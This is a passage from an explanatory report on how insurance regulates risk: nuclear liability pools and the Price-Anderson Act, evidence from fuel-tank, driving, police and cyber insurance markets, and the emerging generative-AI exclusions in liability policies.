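The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the resulting cap on liability at about $16.3 billion. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065.

If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, the pool would pay $500 million and reactor operators would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with one reactor would pay 1% of the damage, whether the accident happened at its own plant or at another company's. Each operator therefore bears very little of the harm its own plant does to outsiders.

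The charge is also the same for every reactor, whether it is well run and in open country or badly run and near a city. Nobody has to price the risk of a very large accident in advance.

Operators might struggle to pay the charge, even though the law spreads it over several years. In 2020, the maximum was $137.6 million per reactor, with no more than $20.5 million due in any one year. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that companies could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that above this some smaller companies and owners of several reactors might default. Some plants belong to a limited liability company that owns little else, and *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined this arrangement because of the risk of nonpayment. A severe accident could also cut operators' income just as the bills arrived, if it led to other reactors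 being shut down. Japan shut down all of its reactors in little more than a year after Fukushima.

### One policy for everyone who might be at fault

A reactor accident could be the fault of the power company, the reactor's designer, the maker of a valve or a maintenance contractor. If ten companies each wanted $500 million of cover against the same accident, insurers would have to provide $5 billion. The pool's policy instead covers the operator and anyone else who is liable for an accident at the site. Seth Breitmaier, who directs specialty risk engineering at ANI, describes this as channelling liability through one policy in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW.

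Under the American version of channelling, a victim can still sue a supplier such as a valve maker, but the operator's cover pays. The international conventions that grew out of the Price-Anderson Act generally make the operator the only company that victims can sue.

Congress added a second simplification in 1966. If the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies involved have to give up several legal defences. A claimant then needs to show only an injury or loss, what it cost, and that the radioactive release caused it. Many state laws at the time would have required proof of negligence.

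Together, these rules leave an underwriter with far fewer questions. The pool still has to estimate how likely a release is at a given site and how much damage it would do, but it doesn't have to predict which of ten companies a jury would blame, or how one state's courts would treat a mistake by a contractor from another. One hard legal question remains, because a person with cancer still has to show that radiation from the plant caused it.

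### A price based on judgement

*Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, a paper from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), calls nuclear insurers' exposure "nonactuarial", meaning that there are too few past claims to base prices on. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the average annual premium in 2025 is $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites.

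The $1.1 million premium for a single-reactor site is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Ignoring expenses, the pool would break even if about one such site in 450 used up its whole policy each year. Engineers estimate a much lower risk. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all 94 operating reactors together, or about 1 in 19,000 a year for each reactor. If every such accident used up the policy, the expected loss per reactor would be only $26,000 a year.

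Part of the difference pays for ordinary claims. From 1957 to 2018, ANI received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, most of it unrelated to any large accident. Much of the rest is an extra charge in case the engineers are wrong.

The pool gives some of this loading back. About 75% of each premium goes into a reserve fund that ANI can use only for losses and claims expenses. After ten years it returns part of the money, depending on the whole industry's losses. A site that pays $1.5 million this year puts about $1.1 million into the fund and might recover most of it in the 2030s. This is a sensible way to price a poorly understood risk, because the insurers don't keep the money if losses turn out lower than they feared. But, as with the mill owners' refunds, a plant can barely increase its own refund by being more careful.

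### What the pool's engineers look for

ANI's inspectors include nuclear engineers, former plant staff and health physicists (specialists in radiation protection). Breitmaier says they aim to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend itself if one is made.

For the policy that covers the public, an inspector looks at how the plant:

- monitors what it releases into air and water, including groundwater
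- protects against fire
- stores and ships radioactive waste
- would respond to an emergency

A separate policy covers contract workers' radiation claims. For that policy, the inspector checks how the plant measures each worker's dose, controls contamination and trains people. Dose records can reveal bad practice before it hurts someone. Even when they prevent no harm, they can save the insurer money years later by showing that a sick worker received too little radiation to have a good claim.

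Inspectors make recommendations, and their findings feed into an engineering rating factor that can raise or lower the plant's premium. Premiums are also higher for sites in densely populated areas, and may be higher for those next to an expensive data centre. If a plant has not dealt properly with a natural hazard such as flooding, ANI may worsen its rating factor or decline to insure it.

Breitmaier doesn't say how far the factor can move a premium. Suppose a poor rating added 20% to the average site's premium, or $300,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the surcharge would equal less than eight hours of revenue, and some of it might be refunded in ten years. A surcharge that small can hardly keep a plant safe. A refusal to insure would matter much more, because operators need proof of financial protection to hold a licence,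 they have always used insurance to provide it, and ANI runs the only American pool that sells it.

This gives the pool the most influence before a plant opens. ANI usually issues a $1 million policy while a reactor is under construction, then follows the owner's progress for years before it provides the full amount. Breitmaier says the small team "does not rubber-stamp new policies". At a site previously used for industry, its engineers want to know exactly what contamination is already in the ground, because ANI won't pay for it.

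In *Engineering for Safety*, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) describes its inspections as independent of those by the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, but says it stays in touch with both to avoid duplication. When ANI judges whether a new operator is ready, it starts with the NRC's work and then reads INPO's.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also misread the situation, but the warning from that incident had not reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

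The pool was insuring the plant at the time of the meltdown, so insurance was not enough to prevent it. The main failures were in training, control room design and the sharing of experience between plants. Today ANI's engineers mostly examine radioactive releases and radiation exposure, which are further removed from the control room.

The pool did better at paying claims. Insurance money was available to pregnant women and families with young children by the time the governor advised them to leave the area. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they didn't spend. Together, some people returned several thousand dollars. The pool also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

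The pool spent $42 million on compensation and $29 million on legal and other expenses. This $71 million total was about half of the $140 million limit, so the other operators never had to contribute. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies kept their defences. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

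Damage to the plant itself cost far more. A pool of insurers paid the operator $300 million under its property insurance, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, while the cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million. Liability insurers could afford to raise their limit to $160 million in the year of the accident, with only modest price increases, because the worst accident in the industry's history had used half of one policy.

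### INPO and the operators' mutual

President Carter's commission of inquiry criticised both the regulator and the industry, and urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that plants met them. In December 1979 the operators set up INPO to do so. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at a site, typically every two years. They watch people work and then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades confidential but discusses them with the chief executives of the other operators.

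Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh, private peer review combined with the personal involvement of top executives. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the executives' involvement the key.

In 1980 the operators also set up NEIL. While Three Mile Island stood idle, its owners had to buy replacement electricity and had no insurance for the cost. The new mutual first insured its members against this cost, and later added property insurance. Since the accident the NRC has required $1.06 billion of cover at each site, and NEIL (2020) notes that the money must go first towards stabilising and decontaminating the reactor. NEIL is now the only company that provides this cover.

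NEIL's loss-prevention department has a panel of staff and contract nuclear engineers. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*, NEIL can charge members a further ten times their annual premium after a bad loss. It has never done so, but it requires members to hold an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral. This requirement is a stronger safeguard against members being unable to pay than the Price-Anderson charge has.

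By most accounts, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The grades are secret, so outsiders can't check how much a poor one raises a member's premium. NEIL has no rival that could poach its members, and they share the savings from a year with few losses.

NEIL also has more to lose from a meltdown than ANI does. At Three Mile Island the property insurers paid more than four times as much as the liability insurers, and the limits on property cover today are about twice as high.

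### Insurers, peers and the regulator

No American reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1980, American reactors produced about 60% of the power they could have produced running nonstop at full power, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. This figure measures reliability more directly than safety, though a plant with fewer breakdowns usually has fewer dangerous ones. From the 1990s, competitive electricity markets also gave owners a strong reason to keep reactors running.

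It is hard to separate the insurers' effect on safety from the effects of federal regulation and INPO, because every operating US reactor has a federal licence, INPO inspections and insurance from ANI and NEIL, and no group of plants went without one of them. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, traces nuclear insurance from the 1950s as a partnership of the government, insurers and power companies, and considers their joint effect on safety. Studying the joint effect seems right, but it can't show what the insurers would have achieved alone.

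The political scientist Joseph Rees makes the best-known case for peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. The Price-Anderson charge, $158 million per reactor, is one measure of this shared risk, but the threat of closure surely mattered more to them.

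Rees also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change, and it had no power to shut the plant down. The NRC did, but ordered a shutdown only in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's backing.

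The regulator probably deserves the most credit, since it can close a plant and it ordered many of the changes in equipment and training after 1979. INPO comes close behind because it finds problems that written rules miss. NEIL strengthens INPO by making membership hard to refuse, though the operators created both bodies and might have supported INPO without an insurance requirement. The case for ANI's inspections is weakest for meltdowns and stronger for smaller harms, such as leaks and poor control of workers' doses, which account for most of its claims.

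### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics say the liability cap lets the industry impose a risk on the public without paying for it. *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that markets should determine insurance and safety, without government incentives. The cap could also make operators less careful, because they aren't liable for damage above it.

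Losses above $16.3 billion are plausible. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the off-site cost of the most extreme accident they could foresee. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion of damage, though this includes losses at the plant.

A rough estimate of the subsidy is the uncovered loss times its probability. The highest loss estimate exceeds the cap by $40.5 billion. At 1 chance in 19,000 a year, the expected uncovered loss is about $2.1 million per reactor, or roughly 27 cents per megawatt-hour. If the 1 in 19,000 chance of core damage is right, this figure is too high, because most core damage would release much less radioactive material, as at Three Mile Island. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per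 reactor, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity.

The answer changes if the subsidy is defined as what insurers would charge to remove the cap. At the pool's present rate of 0.22% of the limit, another $40.5 billion of cover would cost about $89 million a year, more than a quarter of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns at $40 a megawatt-hour. Insurers would charge a lower rate for a layer that losses rarely reach, but they would first have to raise the capital, and none has offered to. Much of the disagreement about the subsidy is over which of these figures to use. *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst's doctoral dissertation, sets out to correct earlier work on both the subsidy's definition and its size.

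Defenders of the Act reply that the federal government has paid almost nothing under it for large reactors, and that victims get a larger guaranteed fund than they would from suing one company. The American fund is larger than the next ten largest national funds combined. But some of those countries, including Germany and Japan, set no upper limit on what the operator owes, so their funds are only the guaranteed part of what victims can claim.

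Japan's experience mostly supports defenders of the American liability cap. The owner of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability but could not pay, and it came under state control in 2012. Without the American cap, the public would still bear whatever a company's assets could not cover. The industry's testimony supports the critics, since companies that say they would leave the industry without the cap must think it is worth a good deal.

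An operator already stands to lose a reactor worth billions of dollars, part of which NEIL insures, and that probably influences how careful it is more than the liability cap does. The cap matters less to the pool, which pays at most $500 million, so its engineers have the same financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident as a $50 billion one.

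## What studies of other insurance markets show, from fuel tanks to cyber

Every American power reactor has the same insurers, so nobody can compare insured plants with uninsured ones. Other markets allow better comparisons, often because one state changed its rules while its neighbours kept theirs.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

Until about 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were bare steel, which rusts and can let petrol leak into drinking water. A 1988 federal rule required petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, which they could do by buying at least $1 million of insurance or joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, whether their tank was rusting steel or new fibreglass, and raised most of their money from a fuel tax.

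By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the outcomes in the two states.

Private insurers based premiums on a tank's age and construction. In 2004, Zurich charged $1,850 a year for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old and as little as $185 for a new double-walled one. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical set of three bare steel tanks from 1975, and another wanted $5,610 a year. When an owner replaced a tank, choosing a double-walled one cost up to $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 5% a year.

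| Leaks per 100 sites a year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at $125,000 per clean-up.

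Michigan began with more leaks and slightly older tanks than Illinois, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The extra fall would then be 0.94, or 14%, which is still a large effect, with about 2,000 leaks prevented.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners hid leaks to avoid the 10% to 20% Zurich added to the premium after one. An owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and the state inspected the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so the difference came from owners replacing bad tanks or closing the leakiest sites, not from Michigan losing more stations.

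The fuel tank case is probably the best evidence that insurers' prices can reduce harm to outsiders. The insurers hardly needed to test anything because a tank's age and material predicted leaks well, and neither could change between renewals unless someone dug up the tank.

### Drivers with a monitor in the car

A driver's habits are harder to observe. One large American car insurer began offering new customers a plug-in device that records mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. Drivers who accept get an immediate discount, and their score raises or lowers later premiums. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million of this insurer's customers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

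Drivers who finished the programme made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterwards, adjusting for the trend among other customers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the reduction would have been 29.5% if the device had been in place for all six months. They counted only liability claims, which are hard to hide because another driver is usually involved.

Safer drivers were more likely to accept the monitoring device. Changed behaviour explained 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and existing differences between the groups explained the rest. After the device was removed, drivers whose monitoring scores were in the best fifth had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those in the worst fifth had 40% more.

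The safer driving stopped when the monitoring ended. Only 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme, and those who declined may have been less able to change how they drive. The insurer did not share the scores with its rivals. In Jin and Vasserman's economic model, forcing the insurer to publish the scores would lead it to offer less monitoring and leave customers worse off. This fits the earlier argument that insurers won't pay for information that competitors can use for free.

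Prices do not influence every dangerous habit. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used sensor data to study drivers who hold their phones at the wheel. Phone use made accidents more likely, but it did not change when drivers' insurance coverage changed. A single text-message warning did have a lasting effect. If people are careless because they aren't thinking, advice from an insurer may change their behavior more than a discount would.

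### Car insurance and road deaths

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined whether drivers take less care once they have any insurance at all. They used data for every American state from 1970 to 1998, when most states made car insurance compulsory.

The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia used this change to estimate the effect of insurance itself. Each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers was associated with about 2% more road deaths.

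If that is right, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%, but deaths went slightly up or slightly down after a state passed a law, depending on the method. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who kept driving without insurance became more careful because they were now breaking the law. The data on uninsured drivers also start only in 1976, so the two estimates cover different years. The 2% figure is evidence of moral hazard, but I would not put much weight on its exact size.

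Some states adopted no-fault systems, in which drivers claim on their own insurance and have only limited rights to sue each other. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this made roads more dangerous, and most could not separate the effect of no-fault rules from that of compulsory insurance because states usually passed both together. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two and also found that no-fault rules raised deaths by about 6%. Drivers seem to take more care when they can be sued, even though they already risk their own lives.

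Only the road-death study compares having insurance with having none, which is the comparison that matters for the net regulatory effect. Michigan's tank owners switched from flat-price cover to cover priced by risk, and the monitored drivers were insured throughout. Those two studies show that insurance that prices or monitors risk can be much safer than insurance that doesn't. They don't show that it is safer than no insurance, although the federal rule on tanks existed partly because many small stations could not have paid for a serious leak.

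### Police departments and the insurers that advise them

Many American cities buy liability insurance against lawsuits over police conduct. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), a summary of his research, the law professor John Rappaport writes that these policies often cover even intentional acts such as assault. This can create moral hazard, but it also gives insurers a reason to intervene. They offer police departments model policies and training, and can threaten to raise a city's premium or drop its coverage. In 2010 the small Californian city of Maywood disbanded its police department after losing its insurance.

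Rappaport's qualitative evidence shows how insurers put pressure on police departments, but it does not measure whether fewer people get hurt as a result. Insurers' reach is also uneven. According to LPE Project, about 30% of mid-sized cities buy cover on the commercial market and others join risk pools. Large cities tend to pay their own claims and at most reinsure the biggest judgments, so the largest police forces deal with insurers the least.

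Excessive force suits this kind of regulation because the injury is usually obvious and the claim expensive. An insurer that wants fewer such claims mostly has to reduce injuries. An unlawful search that delays someone for an hour and embarrasses them may never lead to a claim, so the insurer has little reason to prevent it.

### When avoiding lawsuits is cheaper than avoiding harm

A liability insurer pays when a victim sues successfully, so its expected cost is roughly

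expected claims = number of harmful acts × chance of a successful claim × average payment.

Suppose an employer illegally dismisses ten people a year, each has a 30% chance of winning a claim, and the average payment is $200,000. The expected cost is $600,000 a year. Better managers might halve the number of illegal dismissals and save $300,000. Better paperwork might save the same amount by halving each person's chance of winning, without preventing any illegal dismissals. If the managers cost $200,000 and the paperwork $20,000, both the insurer and the employer will prefer the paperwork.

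In *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), Shauhin Talesh studied employers' insurance against claims by employees. He attended industry conferences, interviewed people in the business and read insurers' materials. He found that insurers gave employers training, handbooks and legal hotlines, but presented discrimination law mainly as a source of lawsuits to avoid. Some of this advice surely also prevents discrimination, since an employer that investigates complaints may stop the behaviour behind them. Talesh did not measure how often this happens.

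Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, seems to involve even less prevention. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers assessed a company's management before setting a price, but did almost nothing to monitor it afterwards. Premiums were too small a part of a large company's costs to change its behaviour much. The directors and officers an insurer would have to monitor also help choose the insurer. Big companies buy this cover in layers from several insurers, so an insurer that monitored the company would pay the whole cost and get only a fraction of the benefit.

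Baker and Griffith's work shows that insurers do little to offset moral hazard here, but not how much extra misconduct results. They did not compare insured with uninsured companies, and nearly all large public companies have this insurance.

### How cyber insurers judged their customers

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to insurance for AI systems, because it covers software that changes quickly and often fails in new ways. A typical policy covers the policyholder's own losses after an attack, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data, as well as claims from people whose data leaked. Many policies also pay ransoms.

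Some cyber losses first fell under "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded them. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the malware was a Russian act of war, which the policies excluded, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2023. Lloyd's of London had meanwhile told its underwriters to state clearly whether their policies covered cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers may repeat this ambiguity with AI, and some insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

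Insurers that did intend to cover cyberattacks usually judged applicants by questionnaire. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, read the forms and pricing rules that insurers had filed with state regulators. Insurers asked about the amount of sensitive data a company held and its security policies, but much less about its technical systems. Some based premiums on the company's revenue, with little or no adjustment for security. Others said they had based their rates partly on competitors' rates.

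A questionnaire is cheap, but the answers can be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Travelers alleged that the company used it only for the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Travelers saved money by investigating after the loss, but a technical check before it sold the policy might have prevented the attack.

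Cyber risk also differs from fuel tank risk because attackers adapt. Ransomware originally encrypted a company's files until it paid, so a good backup was an excellent defence. From late 2019 criminal groups increasingly copied the files first and threatened to publish them, which backups could not prevent. A questionnaire written in 2018 would have assessed a company's protection against the older attacks but not the newer ones.

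### Ransomware losses and the tightening of 2021

Cyber insurance was profitable for several years, and competition for customers again discouraged insurers from asking harder questions about security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a report for the British think tank RUSI, concluded that the industry had done little to improve its customers' security.

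Ransomware ended this period. According to figures from American state regulators, the 20 largest cyber insurers paid out about 45% of their premiums in claims in 2019 and about 67% in 2020, not counting what they spent on staff and brokers. Insurers responded by raising prices, reducing limits for ransomware and refusing applicants without basic defences. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Multi-factor authentication, offline backups and software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack became almost mandatory for cover.

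By 2022 insurers' payout rate was again below half of premiums. The new requirements may have helped, but higher prices would have produced much of the drop anyway. If claims stay the same and premiums double, a payout rate of 67% falls to about 34%.

Ransomware payments across the economy did not show a lasting fall either. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, recorded a drop in 2022, then a record of more than $1 billion in 2023 and about $800 million in 2024. Those totals include uninsured victims, and payments might have been higher without insurers' requirements. But visible computer security, unlike hidden tracking devices in cars, may just lead criminals to choose another victim.

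Insurance may also make each attack more profitable. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, analysed about 480 attacks from the records of the Dutch police and an incident-response company. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but when they did pay, they paid 2.8 times as much. Some of this gap could reflect other differences between insured and uninsured companies. Companies with usable backups were far less likely to pay, which suggests insurers were right to demand them.

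Prices began falling again in 2023 as insurers resumed competing for customers, and were still falling in 2025. This may weaken the requirements over time, although underwriters who remember 2020 are unlikely to drop them all.

### Security scans and claims data

Several newer insurers, including Coalition and At-Bay, scan their customers' systems from the internet for exposed remote-access services or devices with known flaws, and warn customers to fix them. One scan can check thousands of companies at little extra cost, so scanning is worthwhile even for policies too small to justify a visit from an engineer. The insurer can scan again when someone discovers a new flaw, without waiting for the policy to come up for renewal.

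Coalition says its policyholders make less than half as many claims as the market average, and it reported about 1.5 claims per 100 policies in 2024, 7% fewer than in 2023. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a company that sells the scans. Coalition can also turn away badly protected applicants, and its customers are smaller than many other insurers', so the comparison with the market reflects whom it insures as well as any claims it prevents. About 60% of its claims in 2024 involved hacked email accounts or fraudulent bank transfers. These often begin with a deceived employee, so an outside scan will miss most of them.

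*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, 2023) compared customers' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, insurers' best-known demand, cut the chance by a factor of only about 1.4, and only when a company used it everywhere that mattered. Its effect may look small because so many companies claimed to have it, including some that had installed it badly.

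The cyber evidence is less convincing than the evidence on fuel tanks, because companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, and no state abolished security requirements while its neighbour kept them. The data support using these controls to set prices, and they make it likely, but do not prove, that requiring the controls prevents attacks.

### Breach investigations that leave no written report

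After a cyberattack, a company usually calls its insurer's hotline, and the insurer offers it a lawyer from an approved list. The lawyer then hires technical investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Because the lawyer hires them, American rules that protect legal advice and preparation for lawsuits can keep their work confidential, so customers suing over the breach may not be able to obtain it.

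*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, describes how safety can suffer when lawyers supplied through cyber insurers keep investigators' findings out of written reports. An earlier article by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and that they restricted who could see the findings.

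The lawyers have good reason to want as little as possible on paper. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give customers who were suing it a report on its 2019 data breach. The bank had shared the report widely, including with regulators and its accountant, and the court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit.

The lawyer may thereby reduce the damages from this breach but make the next one more likely. The company's own engineers may get only a spoken summary, and the insurer loses information it needs to set prices and choose requirements. Insurers are partly responsible for this problem because they pay for much of the work. Trout lists hiding information among the failures that critics of regulation by insurance cite.

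Trout and colleagues propose several partial remedies. Insurers could encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, and could pool incident data, as some cyber insurers already do through the company CyberAcuView. Governments could clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. Required reports would help insurers learn, but an insurer might have to pay larger damages if a court made a report public. Legally protecting reports about the causes of an attack from disclosure would remove that conflict, but it could leave victims with less evidence.

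Medical insurers got around the problem by using old cases. From the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project reviewed insurers' files on malpractice claims that had already ended, so nobody could lose a case over what the reviewers wrote. They found many deaths and brain injuries in which the patient had received too little oxygen, and judged that better monitoring would have prevented a good share of them. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, but anaesthetists were adopting new monitors and standards at the same time, so its own contribution is uncertain. Waiting for cases to close also means learning years late, which mattered less for anaesthesia than it would for software that changes every few months.

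## What AI insurance covers and excludes

Insurers are treating AI much as they treated cyberattacks after NotPetya. Policies that don't mention AI still cover most insured AI risk, and many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude it. A few specialist firms sell separate AI cover, but its limits are far below what the largest developers could owe.

### What older policies may already cover

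A typical American company holds several liability policies. Commercial general liability insurance pays when the business injures someone, damages their property or commits "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and copying someone's work in an advertisement. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when professional work costs a client money. Other policies cover shareholder suits, employee claims and cyberattacks.

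Insurers wrote most of this wording before generative AI came into common use. The law firm Jones Day argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders, that much of it still applies. General liability insurance could pay if an autonomous vehicle hits someone, and employment cover could pay if a hiring tool discriminates.

National Law Review lists several arguments insurers can make against coverage. General liability policies cover accidents, and an insurer may dispute whether a harmful chatbot reply counts as an accident. An E&O insurer may argue that a consultant who passed on a model's answer was not providing the professional services it agreed to cover.

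The broker Aon estimates that this silent coverage accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times in October 2026. Insurers collected no premium for most of it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market in London, respondents mostly gave opinions because they had little data on how their customers used AI.

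CSIS also reprints a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that seems to show much less cover. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight types of policy as excluded, but many of those exclusions have little to do with AI. For example, a cyber policy doesn't usually pay for a patent suit, whatever software the company used.

### The three standard exclusions

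The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. An insurer that has them on file can attach one when it sells or renews a policy.

| Form | Policy it attaches to | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
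| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (goods already sold, work already finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

A builder might ask a chatbot how much weight a deck can hold, get a wrong answer, and build a deck that collapses under a guest. If the builder's general liability policy has CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can refuse the claim. With CG 40 48 it would still have to pay, because that form leaves bodily injuries covered. None of the forms affects purely financial losses, such as those from a chatbot quoting the wrong price, because general liability insurance already did not cover them.

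The forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if the AI is not the main cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks a contractor could lose cover for a claim if they used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and that estimate contributed to the claim.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. It includes machine-learning systems, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents. A chatbot clearly qualifies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, automated decision tools qualify too, though one that only gives a loan applicant a score might not. Courts have not yet ruled on these questions.

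W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Read literally, the exclusion could apply even if a claimant only alleged that the company had used AI. Carrier Management reports that it also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-made content from someone else.

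Customers can ask an insurer to drop or narrow an exclusion at renewal. The law firm Haynes Boone says success depends partly on how much the insurer values the account, which favours large companies.

### How many insurers use them

Nobody has published a count of policies that exclude AI. The available figures count insurers' requests to state regulators, who in most states must receive a policy form before an insurer can use it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of those records, 2,369 were already in force.

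One insurance group can create dozens of records by filing the same form in many states, and a form can be in force without being attached to any policy. The title of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) therefore overstates its evidence, which is the same 2,369 records. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings early in the year.

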